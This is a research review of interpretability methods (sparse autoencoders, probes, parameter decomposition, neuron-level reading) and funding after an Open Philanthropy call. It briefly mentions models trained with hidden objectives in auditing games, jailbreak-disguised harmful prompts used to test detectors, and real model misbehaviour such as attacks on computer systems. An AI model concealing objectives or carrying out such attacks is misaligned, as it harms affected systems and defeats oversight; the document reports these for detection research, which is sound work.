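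### Checking that a probe has found something

Open Philanthropy also asked for stronger nonlinear probes, but these make the problem from Othello worse, because a probe that can do more computation can more easily construct a variable that the model never computes. Open Philanthropy therefore suggested testing whether the supposed representation works on new data and whether changing it steers the model's output as expected.

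Another suggested check is to train the same probe on randomised labels. In a common version of this test, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Suppose a probe for nouns scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones. The 92% is weak evidence that the model represents nouns, because the probe can learn almost any labelling nearly as well. A simpler probe that scored 89% and 55% would be much better evidence, despite being less accurate on the real labels.

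The last check keeps the real labels but takes the activations from a suitably randomised model, on which the probe should do much worse. In Othello, a linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored only about 35%, so the probe alone can't explain the 99.6%.

Even a probe that passes such checks may target the wrong variable. The nonlinear colour probe in Othello was accurate, and edits based on it worked almost as well as the linear ones. These results showed that the network's activations contained information about the board and that its predictions depended on that information, but researchers found the simpler linear encoding only after they tried a different variable.

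### Features that are not sparse

Open Philanthropy was unsure whether all features are sparse, and gave a token's position in the text as a known exception. Every token has a position, so this feature is always present.

An SAE can still capture a feature that is present on most inputs. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.2. A latent that is active whenever the feature is present adds an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per input to the loss. Dropping the feature and adding its average to the SAE's constant adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in reconstruction error. The loss is lowest when the SAE puts the whole feature into the constant and uses a latent to subtract it when it is absent, which adds only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. On mostly English text, the SAE would therefore learn "not in English" instead of "in English".

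Position is harder because it has no usual value that the constant could absorb. An SAE has to use active latents for position on every token or leave part of it out. Position may also need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues mention Yedidia's finding that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. The request proposed studying how SAEs handle position and using the answer to look for other non-sparse features.

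It also proposed merging narrow "microfeatures", which the sparsity penalty encourages, into more general features. For example, separate latents that detect the repetition of particular words could be combined into one feature for continuing a repeated pattern. Peng and colleagues found that some general latents return in larger SAEs, which suggests that merging won't always be necessary.

Bhalla and colleagues built an automatic grouping method that could serve this purpose. It records whether each latent i is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fits the model

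p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct tie between two latents. A strongly positive Jᵢⱼ means that they tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one that they exclude each other, as latents for different parts of a curve often do. Latents with strong ties of either sign go into one group.

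The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping latents by similar directions, as the original search for circles did, failed in a small test on three known sets of latents. This may be one reason why that search found so few shapes. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. The method is also of little help with non-sparse features. If a latent is active on almost every input, hᵢ explains most of its activity, and its estimated ties to other latents are weak.

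### The case against looking only at activations

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods which study each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". They give several reasons why activations may not reveal the variables the model computes with.

One is that activations contain patterns from the data that the model may not use. A commenter on the post imagined data lying on a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer that only rotates the plane. A dictionary would split the curve into many features, even though the layer rotates every point in the same way.

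The same activations can also have several decompositions. Suppose a layer represents objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular. A dictionary with separate latents for colour and shape needs two active latents for each object, but one with latents for "red square", "red circle" and so on needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latents, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. But when three features of each kind are active at once, the separate dictionary needs six active latents and the combined one needs nine, so the penalty favours the separate latents. Sparsity doesn't depend on what the later layers do in either case.

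Peng and colleagues proved that if activations are built from atomic features, and those features occur in all combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because in this example nothing is both red and blue.

The post also warns that a dictionary could list artefacts as features. For example, if a network needs x² and approximates it by adding up many simple pieces, the dictionary could list those pieces. If all this is right, finding the model's features requires information about how the model computes with its activations. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, goes further, arguing that a model's features don't need to form a dictionary for its activations.

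Several commenters thought the title too strong, and the authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". One objection was that researchers can change a candidate feature and see whether the output responds. The authors replied that this gives some evidence but can't distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. Another objection was that it is useful to know about "red square" even if the model uses "red" and "square" separately. They answered that the individual neurons also contain all the information, with no reconstruction error, and that the whole task is to work out how the model puts it together. That reply is more convincing for prediction than for monitoring.

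Another objection to any weight-based alternative is that two classifiers could have identical weights but differ in safety because they work on different problems. Researchers therefore also need to know what the inputs mean.

### Splitting up the weights

Open Philanthropy suggested decomposing a model's weights directly and pointed to attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) had just introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The request cites both this paper and a separate one on end-to-end SAE training as "Braun et al." Mendel co-wrote both the APD paper and the request.

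APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ, that add up to θ. Each component should hold one mechanism. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, a single component should contain the weights responsible, even if they are spread over several layers. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the fact.

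Training combines three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and penalises any change in the output. The simplicity loss penalises active components that use more directions or more layers than they need. APD recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the method is impractical for large models.

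Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the next version, uses much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A small extra network predicts each piece's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises changes in the output. A piece with g = 0 can thus be fully present, partly present or absent, in any combination with the others.

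Random combinations may miss the harmful ones, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by Goodfire, added a search for the combinations that do the most damage. The resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also penalizes pieces that are needed too often.

The test model was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and activations, into about 10,000 pieces that were ever in use. On average, 205 mattered for any one token. Many pieces had a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of "to be". Most of those examined in the attention layers were spread over several attention heads, the units that researchers usually study there. The team also used its understanding of the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

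VPD does not seem to show feature splitting. When the number of available pieces rose eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same. This is because unneeded pieces may be switched back on at any time. If VPD replaced one mechanism with two full-strength copies, each marked as necessary on half of the inputs, the mechanism's effect would double whenever the unneeded copy was also switched on, and the output would be wrong.

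VPD's reconstruction is still rough. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. With only the pieces whose importance is above zero, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The figure for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by an SAE was similar, at 10%, but the results are hard to compare because VPD replaced nearly all of a far smaller model. Under the usual training objectives, VPD predicted better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the two methods' objectives matched.

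The supposedly unneeded pieces can still distort the model's predictions, which is a more serious problem for a method meant to identify the true mechanisms. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the decomposed model's predictions differ from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure (the KL divergence), and after 160 steps the difference is 25. The team argues that complete robustness might not be desirable, but there is no agreed threshold for how much robustness is enough.

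Parameter decomposition also keeps some of the assumptions that the request was meant to question. It relies on each input needing only a few mechanisms, and VPD penalises frequent use, so it is poorly suited to a mechanism needed on every token. Because each piece reads from one direction, a mechanism that works on a circle would need at least two pieces and some way to group them. The team has a clustering method for this but seldom used it in the analysis. Researchers also still work out what a piece is for by looking at the text on which it matters, as they do with an SAE's latents.

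## Was it right to look beyond sparse autoencoders?

The dispute over SAEs often conflates whether they find the variables that a model computes with and whether they are useful, for example for detecting harmful requests. This research area was about the first question, and practical uses belonged to a different, starred area of the call. The answers may differ. An SAE that only sorted activations into sensible clusters could help someone notice a problem, and one that found every variable could still perform worse than a classifier trained for a single task.

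Most direct comparisons test how useful SAEs are. That is easier than testing whether SAEs find a model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features to check against.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published largely negative results on SAEs in March 2025, a month after the call for proposals. They had worked extensively on SAEs and reasoned that if SAEs would ever make ambitious uses possible, they should already enable something new.

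Their task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. The team thought SAEs might have an advantage here, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

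The baseline, an ordinary linear probe, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The restriction to a few latents wasn't the only cause. If a linear probe has weights w, its weighted sum on the SAE's reconstruction is

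w · x̂ = w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

which is a weighted sum of all the latents plus a constant. With a perfect reconstruction, a probe on all the latents could therefore match the ordinary probe exactly. The team trained linear probes on the reconstructions, and these too did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes in difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels, and SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. Simple methods without SAEs also did about as well at spotting poor-quality datasets, a task for which SAEs had looked promising. Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench covered steering, which means changing what a model writes by pushing its activations towards a concept. Prompting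 worked better than every other method, and SAEs were not competitive. Farrell and colleagues reported negative results on using SAEs for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of all this evidence. They still thought SAEs had some use, but they doubted that SAEs would make a major difference and suspected that the field had over-invested in them. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved niche tasks or simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern used for searching text).

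### What losing to a probe proves

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the harmful-intent test provided little evidence about how well SAEs decompose a model. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into understandable latents, probes limited to a few of those latents might not generalise better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs.

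One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one meant that the SAE had failed to find the right concept. Either harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model, or the SAE is bad at finding it. These possibilities have opposite implications for the request. If the model has no variable for harmful intent, a good SAE shouldn't have a latent for it, and the linear probe is a detector built from other things. Open Philanthropy had excluded probes of that kind from this area.

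A commenter in the discussion with Marks raised an intermediate possibility, that the model has its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical to what the benchmark's labels capture. An SAE that found this concept would lose to a probe trained on the labels, although the SAE's latent would describe the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be closer to the question in the call for proposals, because the model's own concept should then have the advantage. The loss of information in the reconstructions is harder to dismiss, though the model may not use everything the probe used.

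### The search for reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested claims about the model's variables more directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Several earlier papers had compared latents' activations on text with and without step-by-step reasoning, and called the latents with the largest differences "reasoning features". But words such as "wait" are also more common in reasoning text, so a latent that detects only "wait" would pass the same test.

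In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest differences as candidates. They found the words that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into text with no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrased reasoning text so that it no longer did. No candidate met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

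A simplified model in the same paper shows how this could happen. In the model, an activation during reasoning is av₁ + bg, where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait". The reasoning part, bg, varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread over k − 1 other directions, with all k directions at right angles to one another. Even if the SAE has a latent for every direction, the sparsity penalty moves each strength towards zero by λ/2 and removes any smaller than that. Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.2 and the reasoning part is spread over 900 directions. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9. The typical strength along each other direction is about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and the paper's theorem implies that the SAE retains less than 0.3% of the reasoning part's squared length on average.

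The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it can't show that real models lack one. The experiments are stronger evidence, but their standard is strict, since a latent had to pass tests on paraphrases written specifically to make it fail. They also tested latents one at a time, so several latents together might still represent reasoning. The findings count most against naming a single latent after a complex behaviour just because the two occur together.

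### Finding what nobody was looking for

The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, because SAEs need no labels. Smith and colleagues found through their SAE probes that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with brackets. They cleaned up the data before the final comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

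Auditing is a similar use. In one auditing game, investigators had to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Marks, who worked on the game, later noted that semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning, was a good baseline. The game was therefore weaker evidence for the usefulness of SAEs than it had seemed. But semantic search needs the training data, which developers of open models often don't publish.

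Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery and saw more value in cases where people know the problem but have no data that isolates it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gave the example of a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. A person could read the latents and remove those about gender, without any examples in which gender suggested the wrong profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected. A commenter doubted that the problem would be common in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

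The two sides disagreed less about the request's own question. Another researcher in the discussion described SAEs as a tool for making partial sense of activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a way to find the model's "true representational directions". Marks agreed and had never treated them as more than that. So the defence of SAEs as a practical tool didn't conflict with Open Philanthropy's reason for seeking alternatives.

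### Did better scores bring better SAEs?

The request warned against small gains on established metrics. The usual metric for SAEs had been how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, tests whether this metric is a good guide. Its eight measures include the traditional ones. Others assess how well a language model can describe the latents, how often absorption occurs, and how well a few latents detect a labelled concept. Some involve editing, such as removing one piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact.

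Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the traditional metrics did not reliably improve practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on those metrics but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with size. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, warned that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Open Philanthropy's warning was well founded, but the Matryoshka result also suggests that a fairly small change to an SAE can be worthwhile if it targets a known fault.

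SAEBench's broader measures still only indirectly test whether an SAE has found the model's variables. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on measures of this kind. The usual interpretability score can also mislead because, as Smith and colleagues pointed out, it counts every latent equally, however often it is active. If 99 clear latents were each active on 0.1% of tokens and one unclear latent was active on half of them, the average score would be 99%, but the unclear latent would account for more than four fifths of all activity.

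Large-scale training of SAEs has continued anyway. Google DeepMind released a second large collection, Gemma Scope 2, after lowering the priority of SAE research. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. They judged the SAEs by how well they reconstructed the model's activations and preserved its performance, and added a case study in which they steered models towards refusing requests. In the attention layers, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved performance less consistently than those with 16,000, perhaps because of splitting and absorption. These releases suggest that researchers still want SAEs as shared tools, but add little evidence about whether the latents are the right variables.

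### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs rest on the premise that individual neurons are too mixed to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this premise was mostly wrong. These neurons are units in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer.

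Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

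The change comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a different view of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". These look unrelated in a list of examples, but look like one concept that grew when the neuron is followed through training. Cammarata also revisits the best-known example of superposition, an image model that seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs, and argues that no later neuron reads out that combination. He calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts.

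In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. An AI judge given a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, so this test doesn't show whether the judge would wrongly pick similar text that doesn't activate the neuron. The researchers also accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

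*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. That figure doesn't cover concepts a neuron adds on different occasions. A neuron can also subtract its output vector, and subtracting it may have a different meaning from adding it.

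Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues' model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the count includes a group of neurons that is always on. These numbers are for preserving nearly all of a model's predictions, and explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits earlier work with finding sparse and faithful circuits made of neurons.

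Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. Parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, which gives some support to the claim about neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need another method for the residual stream, where many SAEs and probes operate.

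Unlike SAEs, neurons need no extra training. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found a similar result with SAEs. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

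### Where the work and the money went

The two companies behind much of this research have since moved towards practical problems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), co-written by Neel Nanda and six others, announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the direct path to safe AI. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

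One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Anthropic also needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was computing when it acted. These are reasons to look inside models now with whatever tools work, but they don't establish that the older goal was mistaken. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it remains unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. If the companies do less of the basic work, outside funding for it may matter more.

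Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025. A colleague credited Jake Mendel with funding dozens of projects in interpretability and theory, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The grant totals cover all research areas, so they don't show how much went to finding features, let alone to alternatives to SAEs.

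Individual grants offer few clues. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, awarded $499,597 over three years to a project led by Emma Pierson (*UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, 2025). Pierson had used SAEs to find features of text that predict outcomes, such as what makes a restaurant review positive. The new project will look for properties of prompts that cause AI models to give harmful responses, and may try Matryoshka SAEs or transcoders. It uses SAEs for discovery rather than seeking to replace them. Good Ventures also lists $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts at Stanford, without further details. Neither description links the grant to the request for proposals.

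Some researchers questioned the priorities of the whole call. One wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that it contained very little about alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intended. In this researcher's view, only the area on alternatives to adversarial training was directly relevant, and most of the rest was evaluation or basic science that might be useful later. Finding features is basic science because a better list of a model's variables would help people check the model but wouldn't change its behavior.

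The critic still thought evaluation and basic science deserved a lot of effort, and conceded that AI companies can do much alignment research more easily, because it requires a lot of computing power and models close to the state of the art. Another commenter suspected that companies would adopt alignment methods without outside help if the methods improved their products, and would ignore them otherwise. That would be a reason for funders to spend their money elsewhere, but the commenter had low confidence in this view and later called it at least somewhat wrong.
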